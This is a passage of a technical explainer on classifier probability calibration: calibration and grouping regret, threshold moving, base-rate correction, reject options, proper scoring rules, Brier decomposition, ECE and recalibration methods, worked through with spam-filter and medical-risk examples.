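Write c(p) for the proportion of positives among the cases that receive the estimate p, which is the height of the calibration curve at p. A user who sees only the estimate has to treat all these cases alike, and their average true probability is c(p). The best the user can do is to act when c(p) is at least t. Calibration regret is the extra cost of deciding by the raw estimate instead. If the user acts when p is at least some threshold s, which may or may not equal t,

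calibration regret at p = (F + M) × |c(p) − t| if p and c(p) fall on opposite sides of s and t respectively, and 0 otherwise

The table uses the costs of 9 and 1 again, with both thresholds at 0.9.

| Reported probability | Proportion of positives | Size of the error | Calibration regret per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 3.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0 |
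| 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the table, the smallest error causes a loss but the largest does not, so the average size of the errors is a poor guide to the loss at a particular threshold.

An error that is harmless at one threshold can lead to a wrong decision at another. If the estimate is 0.60 and the true proportion of positives is 0.10, a user whose threshold is 0.35, halfway between them, makes the wrong decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this argument to prove that a classifier has zero calibration regret at every threshold only if it is calibrated.

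### Grouping regret

A calibrated estimate can still lead to bad decisions, because cases with the same estimate may have different true probabilities. Grouping loss measures this difference, and for squared error it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share an estimate. If a filter gives the same estimate to messages with no links (η = 0.1) and to equally common messages with one link (η = 0.4), their average true probability is 0.25 and the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225.

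Suppose this filter reports 0.15 for both kinds of message and 0.9 for messages with several links. Suppose also that missed spam costs four times as much as a false alarm, so t is 0.2. The costs for 1,000 messages are as follows.

| Basis for the decision | No links | One link | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported probability, 0.15 | ordinary | ordinary | 820 |
| Calibrated probability, 0.25 | spam | spam | 620 |
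| True probabilities, 0.1 and 0.4 | ordinary | spam | 420 |

The total regret is 400. Recalibration would save 200, which is the calibration regret. The other 200 is the grouping regret, which no function of the reported probability can remove, because the filter doesn't distinguish the two kinds of message. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the split always holds:

regret = calibration regret + grouping regret

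The variance alone doesn't determine the grouping regret. At a threshold of 0.5 it is zero in this example, because 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4 are all below the threshold. The paper therefore gives lower and upper limits. Writing GL for the grouping loss and c for the calibrated probability, the upper limit for the cases that share an estimate is

grouping regret ≤ ½ × (F + M) × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

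For the 800 messages with at most one link, the upper limit is 0.27 per message and the actual regret is 0.25. The lower limit is zero here, and is positive only when the variance is so large that some of the true probabilities must lie on the other side of the threshold from their average. Both limits are highest when the calibrated probability c equals the threshold t, so differences within a group matter most when c is close to t. Further away, any miscalibration that leads to a wrong decision usually matters more than these differences.

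Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict how much a developer gains by repairing a model. They used six pretrained language models for detecting hate speech, 14 data sets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, they estimated the two regrets, repaired the model in several ways and measured how much its decisions improved. The table gives r², the share of the variation in this improvement that each measure explains.

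| Improvement | Best measure | r² | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| From recalibration | calibration regret | 0.88 | very low for calibration errors |
| From retraining part of the model or adding a second one, beyond recalibration | grouping regret | about 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
| From fine-tuning the last layer, in total | sum of the two regrets | 0.83 | at most 0.2 |

The usual measures, such as calibration errors, the Brier score and AUC, are at a disadvantage here because they ignore the costs and the threshold, and the improvement from recalibration depends on both. The evidence also comes from a single kind of task, and some of the data sets combine others. But it supports the theory's main practical claim, that a large calibration error doesn't imply that recalibration will improve decisions.

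The simplest recalibration method, which fits a curve that never decreases, improved decisions more than four others, including two recent ones. Fine-tuning or adding a second model improved decisions further, because these methods can give different estimates to cases that had received the same one. The method that needed the most computation used ten million times as much as the simplest recalibration method.

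### Moving the threshold instead

A user whose costs never change may not need accurate probabilities. If the calibration curve c(p) never falls, it stays at or above t once it reaches t at some reported value s. Acting when the raw estimate is at least s then gives the same decisions as recalibrating and using t, so the calibration regret is zero.

This works for the filter that moves its estimates towards 1/2. When missed spam costs 4, any threshold between 0.46 and 0.49 cuts the filter's cost from 620 to 420. When false alarms cost 4, a threshold between 0.49 and 0.54 cuts it from 380 to 280. The filter with the true probabilities has the same costs, 420 and 280.

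Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment for naive Bayes, whose estimates are usually too extreme but tend to put cases in the right order. For the filter that counts the word "free" ten times, a cost threshold of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The filter raises the true odds to the tenth power, so the right threshold for its raw estimates is about 0.999999. Messages containing "free" receive an estimate of 0.9998 and stay in the inbox, which is correct because their true probability of being spam is 0.7, below the cost threshold.

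Calculating that threshold requires knowing how the estimates are distorted. Perez-Lebel and colleagues consider the two approaches equally demanding because both rely on an estimate of the calibration curve. But a user with one cost ratio needs only one point on the curve, which they can find, for example, by trying several thresholds on held-out cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. A user with many cost ratios needs many points, and finding them amounts to recalibrating the classifier.

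The filter that rounds its estimates to 0 or 1 can't be fixed by changing the threshold, because the filter gives 0 both to messages with no links and to messages with one link. A single threshold also isn't enough if the calibration curve crosses t more than once.

### Treatment decisions for heart disease

Doctors in the United Kingdom have used models of a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to decide whom to treat. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two of these models on data from 2 million patients. The two ranked patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

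The traditional threshold for treatment was a risk of 20%, which implies that missing a patient is four times as bad as treating one unnecessarily. At that threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Using NICE Framingham, which had the slightly better AUC, would therefore mean treating almost twice as many men, many of whom had a risk below 20%.

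Raising the threshold for NICE Framingham could have brought the number back down, and because the model ranked patients well, the higher threshold would probably have selected a similar group. But the right adjustment may vary from place to place. *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations for predicting 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease*, a review of three models, found that they overestimated risk in some populations but not consistently in others, and concluded that there is no simple solution.

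The review also illustrates when calibration regret is zero. Overestimation was greater among high-risk people, but overestimating someone's risk doesn't change the decision to treat them if they are already past the threshold. It can still affect the dose they receive and how they behave. Evidence from a newer British model, QR4, is similar. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that QR4's predecessor, QRISK3, overestimated risk mainly among higher-risk patients in England. QR4 was well calibrated there, but its net benefit, which weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones, was only slightly larger than QRISK3's.

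Moving the decision threshold does not help when the probability itself matters to the patient. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the chance that fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. If the model overestimates that chance, it gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them well.

### When the base rate changes

Developers often train a classifier on data in which one class is more common than it will be in use. For example, a medical study might recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease that is rare in the population. If the cases within each class have the same distribution in training and in use, the developer can correct the probabilities without retraining.

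By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the positive class are the product of two factors. One is how much more common the case's features are among positives than among negatives. The other is the base-rate odds, the proportion of positives divided by the proportion of negatives. The first factor doesn't change, so dividing by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

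Suppose spam rises from 38% of messages to 50%. The base-rate odds rise from 0.61 to 1, so the correction multiplies all odds by 1.63. The table shows this correction for three filters that gave identical labels before the change.

| Original estimates | Corrected estimates | Error rate before correction | Error rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.52, 0.94 | 27.9% | 26.2% |
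| Odds squared: 0.01, 0.31, 0.99 | 0.02, 0.42, 0.99 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Moved towards 1/2: 0.46, 0.49, 0.54 | 0.58, 0.61, 0.66 | 27.9% | 50.0% |

One-link messages are now slightly more likely to be spam than ordinary. The correction rightly changes their label in the first filter but fails to change it in the second. The third filter's estimates for messages with no links and with one link were so close to 1/2 that the correction moves both past it, and the filter labels everything spam. Correcting wrong probabilities can therefore do more harm than leaving them alone. Elkan points out that the formula is about true probabilities and does not depend on how a classifier estimates them.

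The effect is larger when the base rates are very different. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* describes an X-ray screening system trained on equal numbers of images with and without cancer, although only 1 person in 1,000 in the population has the disease. After correcting for the population's base rate, a predicted cancer probability of 90% becomes 0.9%, and 99% becomes 9%. Both predictions get the label "cancer" on the balanced data, but a doctor might treat a 9% risk very differently from a 0.9% risk. The developers could not make this correction if the system reported only labels.

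In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) tested the correction for changed base rates on a neural network. They trained the network on artificial data with equally common classes, then tested it on sets in which 10% to 90% of cases were positive. With 10% positives, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. With 40% to 60% positives, it made almost no difference.

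Users often don't know the new base rate, but they can estimate it from unlabelled cases. Saerens and colleagues start with the old base rate, correct the probabilities, and average the corrected probabilities to get a new base rate, repeating these steps until the result stops changing. When the true rate was 10%, their method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy still reached 93.6%. An older method, which uses only the predicted labels and the classifier's known error rates, estimated 18.1%. The researchers warn that their method requires reasonably good probabilities, which the network apparently provided.

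The same formula explains why developers sometimes change the training data to allow for unequal costs. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negative training cases by nine makes a learner with a threshold of 1/2 act as if its threshold were 0.9. But with naive Bayes, this changes only the base rates that the classifier uses. An estimate of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and the extra negative cases reduce them to 11 to 1. These odds are still above 1, so the classifier acts, as it would with the original data and a threshold of 0.9. Elkan recommends training on the original data and applying the costs to the probabilities afterwards.

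### Refusing to answer

Some systems can pass a difficult case to a person instead of choosing a label. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1 and refusing costs d. The expected cost of the best label is 1 minus the probability of the top class, so the system should answer only if

probability of the top class ≥ 1 − d

This is Chow's rule. Chow (1970) showed that it gives the best possible trade-off between errors and refusals, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the version based on costs. With two classes, the rule replaces the single threshold of 1/2 with thresholds at d and 1 − d, and the system refuses the cases between them.

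If a wrong label costs 1 and refusing to label a message costs 0.2, the spam filter should label a message only when the top class has a probability of at least 0.8. The filter with the true probabilities refuses the 400 one-link messages and makes 60 mistakes on the rest, for a total cost of 140. The filter that rounds its estimates never refuses, and its total cost is 220. The filter that moves them towards 1/2 refuses every message, for a total cost of 200. An overconfident classifier therefore labels too many messages and an underconfident one refuses too many, even though their labels are equally good.

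The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the estimates worsen the trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which had advantages in its experiments on remote-sensing images. As with unequal costs, adjusting the thresholds can compensate for some errors in the probabilities.

### Ranking cases and combining evidence

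An organisation with limited staff may need to know which cases to check first. Suppose a team can inspect 600 of the 1,000 messages in the spam example. If it uses the true probabilities, it checks every message with a link and finds 340 of the 380 spam messages. Now suppose the filter gives 0.4 to messages without links and 0.1 to those with one link. Its labels and error rate stay the same, but the team checks the messages with several links and those with none, and finds only 220 spam messages.

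A classifier can rank cases correctly without calibrated probabilities. With the filter that moves its estimates towards 1/2, the team would also find 340 spam messages. But the right order is not enough when some cases matter more than others. Suppose a bank can investigate only one of two transactions, one for $1,000 with a 0.1 probability of fraud and one for $200 with a probability of 0.6. The expected losses are $100 and $120, so the bank should investigate the second. If the classifier gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, their order is still right, but the expected losses appear to be $300 and $140, and the bank investigates the wrong transaction.

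Users may also want to combine a classifier's output with other information. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* considers a hospital with one model for X-rays and another for blood tests. If the two kinds of evidence are independent within each class, the combined odds are

combined odds = odds from X-ray × odds from blood test / base-rate odds

The division is necessary because both models' odds already include the base rate. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer, and that the X-ray model gives one patient a 0.3 probability of cancer and the blood model gives 0.25. Each model alone labels the patient healthy, but both probabilities are well above the base rate, and the combined probability is 0.56. If the X-ray model had wrongly reported 0.1, its own label would have been the same, but the combined probability would have been 0.25, changing the combined label from cancer to healthy.

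### Vapnik's advice

All these uses benefit from good probability estimates, but producing them may take more data than finding good labels. Vapnik (1999), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, advises people with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". The support vector machine, which he helped invent, follows this advice.

Vapnik's argument concerns methods that first estimate the density of each class, meaning how common each combination of features is within it. If both classes follow normal distributions with n features, the best rule generally has n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, while a linear rule has about n. With 256 features, that is 33,152 against about 256. A dataset large enough to fit the linear rule well may be far too small to fit the best rule. Vapnik notes that the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested using the linear rule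 even when it is not theoretically correct.

Classifiers such as logistic regression estimate the class probabilities directly, without estimating densities, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to them. But in *Theory of Learning* (2020), Vapnik describes direct estimation of the class probability as an ill-posed problem too, meaning small changes in the data can greatly change the solution. Friedman's simulations fit this view, since the labels improved with more data much faster than the probabilities did. But Audibert and Tsybakov proved fast rates for plug-in classifiers, so estimating probabilities first doesn't have to make the labels worse.

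*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* gives several reasons to estimate probabilities anyway. If a financial company revises the costs it assigns to errors, it can change the threshold on its probabilities, whereas with only a rule that produces labels it would have to go back to the training data and solve the problem again. The textbook adds that probabilities make it possible to decline to classify some cases, correct for a new base rate and combine models.

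The advice is also hard to follow when costs vary between cases. A bank could train a rule that takes the size of each transaction into account, but the rule would depend on the costs the bank assumed during training. If the cost of annoying a customer rose from $20 to $50, the bank would have to retrain it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues add that retraining may be too expensive for a large pretrained model, and impossible for users who can reach the model only through the developer's interface.

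Vapnik's advice suits a developer who knows the costs and the base rate and expects them to stay the same. A developer who supplies one model to many users with different costs cannot know which threshold each user will apply, and so needs to estimate the probabilities.

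## Scoring probabilities separately from labels

A developer who supplies probabilities to many users needs to know whether those probabilities are good. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, so any score has to compare the reported probabilities with the actual outcomes. The error rate is one such score, but it depends on the probabilities only through the label the classifier chooses.

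### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of a reported probability and an outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if, on average, no report scores better than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. A strictly proper rule therefore encourages forecasters to report what they believe.

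The table compares the Brier score with other losses for a case whose true probability of being positive is 0.7. The Brier score is the squared gap between the reported probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. Each number is an expected loss, so lower is better.

| Reported probability | Zero-one loss | Absolute error | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (the truth) | 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.210 | 0.61 |
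| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.460 | 0.220 | 0.63 |
| 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.496 | 0.246 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.294 | 1.39 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.504 | 0.254 | 0.70 |

Zero-one loss is proper because no reported probability has a lower expected loss than the true one. It isn't strictly proper because, with two classes, if the true probability of a class is above 1/2, every report above 1/2 has the same expected loss. With more classes, any set of estimates that gives the most probable class the highest value does as well as the true probabilities. The Brier score and log-loss are strictly proper, so only the true probabilities minimize their expected loss.

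Absolute error is not a proper score, because forecasters can lower their expected error by exaggerating. If an event's probability is above one half, for example, expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of 1. Brehmer and Gneiting show how to make such a score proper by replacing each forecast with the one that would minimize the expected score if the original forecast were correct. For absolute error, this means rounding each probability to 0 or 1, which gives zero-one loss. They call zero-one loss the most popular performance measure in two-class problems.

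The expected Brier score has a simple form:

expected Brier score = η(1 − η) + (η − η̂)²

The first term is the same for every classifier, so when two classifiers are scored on the same large set of cases, the difference between their Brier scores estimates the difference between their average squared errors against the true probabilities. A developer can use this to tell which classifier's probabilities are closer to the true ones, even when the true probabilities are unknown.

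According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Both scores are strictly proper.

### One threshold or all of them

A user who acts when the estimate reaches a threshold t implicitly assigns a loss of t to a false alarm and 1 − t to a miss, up to a common factor. If a case with estimate η̂ turns out to be positive, every user with a threshold above η̂ has missed it and incurs a loss of 1 − t. Integrating these losses over thresholds from η̂ to 1 gives (1 − η̂)²/2. If the case is negative, every user with a threshold at or below η̂ has raised a false alarm and incurs a loss of t, and the integral is η̂²/2. Each total is half the Brier score for that case, so the Brier score is twice the average loss to users whose thresholds are spread evenly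 between 0 and 1.

This explains why 0.49 has a better Brier score in the table than 0.99, although 0.99 gives the better label. An estimate of 0.99 leads users with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.99 to the wrong decision, while an estimate of 0.49 does so only for thresholds between 0.49 and 0.7, a narrower range. Zero-one loss measures only decisions made at a threshold of 1/2.

Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, express proper losses for two classes in this way, provided that a perfect forecast has no loss:

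loss = sum over all thresholds t of w(t) × (cost to a user with threshold t)

The sum is an integral, and w(t) is the weight the loss gives to threshold t. Zero-one loss puts all its weight at 1/2. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and log loss gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 1/2 and about 101 at t = 0.01.

The log-loss is therefore much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, estimates of 0.001 and 0.019 have the same expected Brier score, but the expected log-loss exceeds its minimum by about five times as much for 0.001 as for 0.019. The log-loss is infinite if the classifier gives a probability of 0 to something that happens, however good its other forecasts are.

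Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method for comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule and every simple problem with two possible decisions as special cases. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace the integral behind this method to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues and credit Schervish with recognising it as a sum over decision problems with different costs.

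A proper loss is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds has positive weight. Reid and Williamson extend the definition of a classification-calibrated loss from the threshold 1/2 to any threshold. A loss meets their definition at a given threshold if restricting the estimate to the wrong side of it always raises the lowest achievable expected loss. They prove that a loss for probability estimates meets the definition at every threshold if and only if it is strictly proper.

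The true probability is on the right side of every decision threshold. If a loss is strictly proper, only the true probability minimises its expected value, so minimising it leads to the right decision at every threshold. If the loss isn't strictly proper, some other estimate does at least as well as the truth for some case. A user whose threshold lies between that estimate and the truth could then make the wrong decision without increasing the expected loss.

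The theorem describes the estimate that minimises the loss. It doesn't imply that the classifier with the lower Brier score makes better decisions at every threshold, as the estimates of 0.49 and 0.99 show.

In 2017, Assel and colleagues raised the related objection that the Brier score counts decision thresholds no doctor would use. Doctors deciding whether to take a lymph node biopsy, for example, might consider thresholds between 5% and 20%. Suppose one patient has a true risk of 90% and an estimate of 50%, and another has a true risk of 2% and an estimate of 15%. The squared error is more than nine times as large for the first patient, but every threshold from 5% to 20% leads to the right decision. For the second patient, any threshold from 5% to 15% leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

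Flores and colleagues average the costs only over the plausible thresholds. This gives restricted versions of the Brier score and the log-loss for users who know the ratio of their error costs roughly but not exactly.

### Splitting the Brier score

A poor Brier score can have several causes, and only some of them can be fixed. Shaker and Hüllermeier split the expected score into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. Calibration loss is the gap between the estimates and the calibrated probabilities. Grouping loss is the variation in true probability among cases with the same estimate. Irreducible loss comes from the uncertainty of the outcomes. The same split works for any strictly proper score.

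In the paper's example, a decision tree divides a small set of points into a left and a right group. It uses the proportions in its training data to estimate the probability of the positive class as 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right. The true probabilities average 0.75 and 0.25. True probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the left, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the right, reproduce the paper's figures for this tree. The paper adds up the squared errors for both classes, so its scores are twice the two-class Brier score used so far.

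- Calibration loss: 2 × 0.05² = 0.005.
- Grouping loss: twice the variance of the true probabilities within a group, or 2 × 0.0125 = 0.025.
- Irreducible loss: the average of 2η(1 − η), or 0.35.

The total is 0.38. The tree already gives every point its best label, so the remaining 0.03 of avoidable loss does not show up in the error rate. Recalibration could remove only 0.005 of that 0.03.

Shaker and Hüllermeier compare this tree with a simpler one and a more complex one.

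| Tree | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The last row's parts add up to 0.76, presumably because of rounding. The fully grown tree has high calibration and grouping losses, partly because it reports only 0 or 1 and so still puts all the points into two groups.

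The same split shows how the spam filters in earlier sections differ. The scores below use only the probability of spam, and all have an irreducible part of 0.150.

| Estimates for no links, one link, several links | Error rate | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Odds squared: 0.01, 0.31, 0.99 | 22% | 0.008 | 0 | 0.158 |
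| Merged: 0.25, 0.25, 0.9 | 22% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.168 |
| Rounded: 0, 0, 1 | 22% | 0.052 | 0.018 | 0.220 |
| Moved towards 1/2: 0.46, 0.49, 0.54 | 22% | 0.081 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Base rate: 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 38% | 0 | 0.086 | 0.236 |

The last two filters have almost the same Brier score, but recalibration would lower the score of the filter with estimates near 1/2 to 0.150 and would not improve the base-rate filter's score. On real data, the grouping and irreducible parts are hard to separate because both depend on the true probabilities.

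A Brier score also means little without a comparison. A score of 0.150 is the best possible for a filter that uses only the number of links, but it could be poor on a problem with clearer cases. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise comparing scores directly only when they refer to the same cases. Weather forecasters often use a skill score, which is 0 for a reference forecast such as the base rate and 1 for perfect foresight. The filter with the true probabilities has a skill score of only 0.36. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score, but with the Brier score the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

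### Expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows the direction of a classifier's calibration errors as well as their size. Flach explains in a tutorial that underconfidence typically produces an S-shaped curve. If a two-class classifier is overconfident for one class and underconfident for the other, all its estimates need to move in the same direction.

The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number:

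ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |proportion of positives − average estimate|

Suppose a quarter of the cases have an average estimate of 0.9 and 80% of them are positive. The rest have an average estimate of 0.2 and 20% are positive. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.025. With several classes, Shaker and Hüllermeier average this quantity over the classes, while Guo and colleagues compared the probability of the predicted class with how often that class was correct. ECE values from different papers may therefore measure different things.

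The ECE also depends on the bins. Suppose 100 cases receive a probability of 0.62 and 52 of them are positive, while another 100 receive 0.68 and 78 are positive. A single bin from 0.6 to 0.7 has an average probability of 0.65 and 65% positives, so the ECE is zero. If each value has its own bin, the ECE is 0.10.

Narrow bins can make calibration error look larger than it is, because they hold few cases and chance alone separates the estimates from the observed frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated classifier always reports 0.5, the average gap between that estimate and the observed frequency is about 0.12 with 10 cases in a bin, 0.04 with 100 and 0.004 with 10,000. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which, on small data sets, a perfectly calibrated model could have a higher measured calibration error than a mediocre one.

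Researchers have not agreed on how many bins to use for the ECE. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, mention recommendations of 10 to 20 bins and of the square root of the number of cases, which would be 100 bins for 10,000 cases. They consider the ECE more useful for comparing models than for judging whether a single model is good enough. They propose instead a statistical test that fits a correction to the probabilities and checks whether the correction improves the fit by more than chance would. The test detects only errors that its type of correction can describe.

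Even with better bins, the ECE would not be sufficient on its own. In the spam example, the filter that gives every message 0.38 has an ECE of zero, and the filter with squared odds has an ECE of 0.09. A developer who selected models by ECE alone would therefore choose the filter that ignores the message.

### What recalibration repairs

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana, made the different kinds of distortion widely known in 2005. In an early version of the study, they tested 2,000 models on each of seven problems, using seven learning algorithms. Neural networks, which were much smaller then, and bagged trees gave the best-calibrated probabilities.

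One published paper found that boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, moved probabilities away from 0 and 1, producing an S-shaped distortion. Naive Bayes moved them toward 0 and 1.

The paper tested two repairs. Platt scaling passes the classifier's score s through a logistic curve:

recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Developers fit the slope a and the shift b on held-out data. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never decreases. As Menon and colleagues describe it, the method sorts the held-out cases by score and finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities with the smallest squared error against the outcomes.

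Suppose five held-out cases, ordered from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The cases keep their order, except that the second and third now tie. Menon and colleagues also point out a weakness at the ends of the score range. Any new case with a score above the fourth would receive a probability of 1, based on two cases. If one such case were negative, the log-loss would be infinite.

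After recalibration, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities. The ranking of methods therefore depended on whether the researchers recalibrated them first.

Kull, Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, report that their method is as easy to fit as a logistic curve and works better for naive Bayes and AdaBoost. A rising logistic curve applied directly to reported probabilities is S-shaped, but naive Bayes estimates usually need an inverse-S-shaped correction.

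Recalibration can change labels as well as probabilities, depending on the method.

| Method | What it fits | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one number that divides all the scores | keeps every label |
| Platt scaling | a slope and a shift | can change labels near 1/2 |
| Isotonic regression | any non-decreasing curve | can change labels |
| Vector scaling, or the method of Vennos and colleagues | a separate scale and shift for each class | can change labels |

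Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 to three classes. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, and the first class still has the highest probability. If a method instead multiplies the second class's odds against each of the others by 1.5, the probabilities become 0.375, 0.50 and 0.125, and the label changes to the second class.

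Recalibration can improve a classifier's labels. The spam filter that halves every probability labels all messages ordinary and has an error rate of 38%. Isotonic regression with enough data would restore the estimates to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the error rate would fall to 22%. With little held-out data, isotonic regression can also make the labels worse. Temperature scaling avoids this risk, but it can't correct a classifier that systematically favours one class.

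Temperature scaling depends only on the ratios between a classifier's reported probabilities, so it doesn't need a network's internal scores. It fails mainly when some probabilities are exactly zero, as a random forest's vote shares can be. Vennos and colleagues argue that temperature scaling and vector scaling both need the internal scores and so can't be used with random forests, which is too strong for temperature scaling. Their own method works on the reported probabilities. In one of their examples, it lowers a neural network's confidence that a blurry image shows a plane from 0.94 to 0.80, which matches how often such predictions were right.

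Shaker and Hüllermeier compared the methods on 30 data sets but used only random forests, so evidence on which method works best in general is limited.

### Choosing a model by its accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether to choose classifiers by accuracy. Friedman wrote in a 1997 paper that when accurate labels are the goal, "focusing on improved probability estimation may be misguided". In his nearest-neighbour simulations, choosing K by the Brier score would have produced worse labels.

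In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, rejects accuracy as a criterion because it changes abruptly when an estimate crosses the threshold. With 1,000 cases and a threshold of 0.5, moving one estimate from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changes the accuracy by 0.001, while moving it from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves the accuracy the same.

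Harrell gives a simulated example with 400 people, 57% of whom have the outcome. The log-odds of the outcome are 0.04 × (age − 50), plus 0.75 for men. He fitted models with age, sex, both or neither. The standard statistical test and the AUC both showed that age and sex mattered, but the model with only age had the highest accuracy.

The size of the effect explains how this can happen. If men and women are equally common, a model that uses only age switches its label at about age 41. The full model, which also uses sex, switches at about 31 for men and 50 for women. Adding sex therefore changes the label only for men between 31 and 41 and women between 41 and 50, whose true probabilities all lie between 0.41 and 0.59. If these people make up a quarter of the sample, adding sex should prevent about nine errors, but chance typically shifts the difference between the models' error counts by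 about ten.

Harrell calls accuracy improper in the title of his article, but in the text he says more precisely that it isn't strictly proper. Because accuracy is proper, no model can be more accurate than the true model on the whole population. His example therefore shows that accuracy is too insensitive to detect a real predictor in a small sample. The Brier score and log-loss would usually detect it with less data.

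Harrell's other objection, in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), is that a label combines a prediction with a decision, and so prevents the user from choosing how much weight to give each kind of error. A doctor who sees a 40% risk may order another test, which a label of "healthy" would not suggest. In replies to readers, Harrell says it is better to estimate each person's risk first and then apply those weights.

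One reader replied to Harrell that some methods designed to produce labels also estimate probabilities. Reid and Williamson's results support this for boosting that minimises the exponential loss. There, a score of v corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), so a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88. Harrell accepted the point for methods that produce a continuous score, but not for those that output only a label.

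Harrell and Friedman differ mainly over how often labels are enough. Harrell accepts labels when the features make the answer nearly certain, as in reading printed characters, and when a single right answer exists. Friedman's 2006 comment uses a similar example, a machine that reads postal codes, where twice as many errors cost the post office twice as much.

A heavily smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier can have poor probabilities and still rank cases well, so a developer can choose the K that gives the best labels and then recalibrate the probabilities. A fair comparison of models by Brier score should therefore include recalibration wherever the developer would use it.

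### Which measure answers which question

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability), and CHIL (health). Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML and FAccT, appearing in more than half of the papers, while AUC was the most common at CHIL. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log-loss. These counts don't show how many papers chose the wrong measure, and the language model may have misread some papers.

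Flores and colleagues object that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would treat wrongly imprisoning someone and wrongly releasing someone as equally bad. They also discuss Hand's argument that AUC also averages over thresholds, but with weights that come from the model's own scores. Two models with the same AUC may therefore have been scored under different assumptions about how bad each kind of error is.

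In their guide, the choice of measure depends on whether the user knows the threshold and whether the decisions are independent. Decisions are not independent when, for example, a hospital must choose the ten patients who most need its ten intensive-care beds, because one patient's place depends on the others' scores. The table combines their recommendations with the measures of calibration. Net benefit, which suits a known threshold t, is the share of all cases that the user correctly acts on, minus t/(1 − t) times the share wrongly acted on.

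| Question | Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the label right? | Error rate | unequal costs and the size of the probabilities |
| How good are decisions at one known threshold? | Net benefit, or average cost | every other threshold |
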